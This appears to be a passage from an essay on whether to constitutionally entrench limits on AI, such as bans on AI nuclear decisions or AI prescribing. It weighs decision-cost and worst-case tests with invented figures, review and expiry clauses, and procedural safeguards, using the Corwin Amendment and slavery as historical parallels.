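Irreversible harm is a poor test on its own for whether to entrench a limit on AI, because supporters and opponents of the limit can both point to it. A limit that stops AI systems from prescribing drugs could prevent deaths from wrong prescriptions, but patients could also die waiting for a doctor. The test is more useful if it covers only harm from which a whole society could not recover.

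Testing for harm to people without a vote gives the right answer on slavery, but only if the person applying the test counts enslaved people. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. Many officials of the time would have applied the test and found no harm.

Appealing to the power to choose again has the same weakness. A defender of the Corwin Amendment could accurately say that it protected each state's power to choose, but it did not protect that power for the people enslaved there.

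*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* instead compares what the average member of the majority gains from a change with what the average member of the minority loses. If 60 voters each gain 1 from a repeal and 40 each lose 2, the repeal passes by simple majority although it does more harm (80) than good (60). A two-thirds rule would stop it. But the result again depends on who is counted. Slaveholders stood to lose a great deal from abolition and many northern voters stood to gain little, so a count of voters alone might have favored the Corwin Amendment, but including the about four million enslaved people reverses that result.

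So none of the tests is fully neutral, but it still helps to ask who suffers if the drafters are wrong. If the ban on AI nuclear decisions is a mistake, its drafters and their families share the danger with everyone else, whereas nearly all the harm from the Corwin Amendment's drafters' mistake would have fallen on people who had no say in it.

### Comparing the costs

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose how many people must agree to a decision. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, summarizes the two costs involved. External costs are the harms that people suffer from decisions others take without their agreement. They fall as the required majority grows, and reach zero when everyone must agree. Decision-making costs are the costs of reaching agreement, and they rise. For each type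 of decision, the best threshold *n* has the smallest total:

total cost(*n*) = external cost(*n*) + decision-making cost(*n*)

In an invented example, external costs plus decision-making costs total 40 + 5 = 45 under a simple majority, 15 + 15 = 30 under a two-thirds majority, and 0 + 80 = 80 under unanimity, so two-thirds is best. The method favors existing law because external costs include harm from decisions that pass but not harm from decisions that fail. A unanimity rule would not have protected enslaved people, who were already suffering under existing law.

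Ghoroghi adapts the comparison to decide which rules to entrench. He considers AI agents that manage heating and energy in buildings, where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of different energy prices or climates in 25 years. He therefore replaces expected losses with worst-case losses over the range of disputed probabilities. Under his test, a rule should be entrenched when the worst-case loss from leaving it amendable is greater than the worst-case loss from rigidity and delay.

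The test can also be tried on two national AI limits. Every number below is invented, and the costs are in deaths.

For the nuclear ban, suppose a war would kill 100 million people. The chance that a later majority lifts the ban and causes such a war is between 0.01 and 1 percent, with a best guess of 0.1 percent. The ban could also cause a war by blocking an AI system that would have caught a false alarm. The chance of that is between 0.01 and 0.2 percent, with a best guess of 0.15 percent.

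Suppose that lifting the ban on AI prescribing too early would kill up to 2,500 patients a year, and that a legislature would need two years to restore the ban. Suppose also that if the ban were kept too long, up to 4,000 people a year would die for lack of care, and that an entrenched ban would take ten years to remove.

| Case | Cost if amendable | Cost if entrenched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
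| Nuclear, worst cases | 1% × 100 million = 1,000,000 | 0.2% × 100 million = 200,000 | Entrench |
| Nuclear, best guesses | 0.1% × 100 million = 100,000 | 0.15% × 100 million = 150,000 | Leave amendable |
| Nuclear, AI might prevent more wars | 1,000,000 | 2% × 100 million = 2,000,000 | Leave amendable |
| Prescribing, worst cases | 2,500 × 2 = 5,000 | 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 | Leave amendable |
| Prescribing, one faulty system used nationwide | 25,000 × 2 = 50,000 | 40,000 | Entrench |
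| Prescribing, ban removable within a year | 5,000 | 4,000 × 1 = 4,000 | Entrench |

The prescribing limit and the nuclear ban initially get different results because a legislature can correct a mistake about prescribing but can't undo a nuclear war. Every result can change, though. The nuclear ban passes if judged by worst cases but fails if judged by best guesses, so the choice of method matters as much as the facts. The ban also fails if AI might be much better than people at preventing war.

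The figures in the table apply only if the government obeys an entrenched ban. If presidents would ignore it in nine out of ten of the crises it was written for, its benefit falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000. The harm it does could stay near 200,000, since officials would still obey it in calmer times, and it would again be better to leave the ban amendable.

A worst-case test also favors whoever can defend the most frightening scenario. Supporters of the Corwin Amendment could have pointed to the risk of a civil war, and the war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people. Ghoroghi expects the harm from leaving a rule amendable to fall typically on absent or future people. In 1861, rigidity would also have harmed people excluded from the decision, so a fair version of the test has to include such people whether the harm comes from entrenching a rule or from leaving it amendable.

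### Speed of change

The prescribing figures depend heavily on how long a bad rule lasts, and that duration matters more when the technology changes quickly. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off wonder, then fear, then legislation. Such laws can lock in early designs and protect established companies from competition. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for injury. If laws about a technology age badly, entrenching them will make the problem worse because they will be harder to change.

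This objection is strong against entrenching a rule on prescribing but weaker against the nuclear ban, because compensation is useless after a nuclear war. Fast progress can also be a reason to act early, as the Norwegian opponents of oil exploration saw.

**Review dates.** A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule on a schedule but leaves it in force unless they change it. Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution provided for a Council of Censors every seven years, which could call a convention to amend the constitution. The only council that met, in 1783 and 1784, was divided and didn't call one. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and they rejected one in 1997 and 2017. A review gives a rule's opponents a regular chance to argue against it, but it doesn't lower the threshold for changing it.

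An **expiry clause** ends a rule unless a later majority renews it. The blogger dhalikias (2025) describes two modern versions of Jefferson's idea. The political theorist Richard Tuck favors a referendum on fundamental constitutional questions once a generation. Leah Downey wants the Federal Reserve's charter to lapse at regular intervals, so that Congress has to renew it. Its original charter ran for 20 years, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927.

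A law can expire at a bad moment. The First Bank of the United States also had a 20-year charter, which Congress let lapse in 1811 by one vote in each house. War with Britain began the next year, the government struggled to borrow, and Congress chartered a second bank in 1816. If a nuclear ban came up for renewal during a crisis, its opponents would only have to block renewal to end it.

If the legislature is deadlocked, a ban subject to review stays in force, while a ban with an expiry date lapses. Review suits the nuclear ban because lifting it wrongly would be more dangerous than keeping it too long, and expiry suits a ban on AI prescribing because the reverse is true. A drafter could also let only the entrenchment expire, so that after ten years the ban would remain but a simple majority could lift it.

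The founders' temporary protection of the slave trade worked somewhat like this. Congress banned the importation of enslaved people from January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The time limit kept the wrong from becoming permanent, but traders brought in tens of thousands of people before the protection expired.

**Automatic adjustment.** Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes laws that change automatically when AI reaches a set threshold. For example, a law could allow AI models to work with laboratory robots on new biological agents, but ban this once the models became too dangerous. A ban on AI prescribing could instead lift once a system had made fewer serious errors than doctors for two years. Somebody would have to run that comparison honestly, and companies would have a reason to build systems that do better on the test than with patients. Skladany wants legislators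 to stay free to amend these laws, so his proposal deals with changing technology but wouldn't stop a later majority from removing the limit.

**Entrenching a procedure.** A constitution could also leave the answer open and protect the way of reaching it:

"Congress shall not let an AI system decide on nuclear use except by two laws, passed at least one year apart, with a general election between them."

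Each law would need only a simple majority, and a president could veto either one. A panicked Congress could not lift the ban alone, but a majority that still wanted to lift it after an election could do so. This follows Waldron's advice to answer panic with delay. The delay would not protect the ban against a rivalry that lasts for decades, and someone would still have to define "decide".

Elster describes another option, an independent board with a stated goal. Many countries let a central bank board of this kind control the money supply, because a fixed rule would be either too crude for unexpected events or impossibly complicated. A board for military AI could likewise judge each new system. But its members might become too rigid or care too much about their reputation, and Elster suggests letting a legislative supermajority remove such a board. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter*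 probably lets the president fire the board's members before the legislature acts, unless the Constitution itself protected them.

A delay also limits the damage if the drafters are wrong. If the Corwin Amendment had required two votes of Congress with an election between them, it would have postponed abolition by about two years instead of trying to rule it out forever. Two more years of slavery would still have been a grave wrong to four million people, none of whom could have voted in that election.
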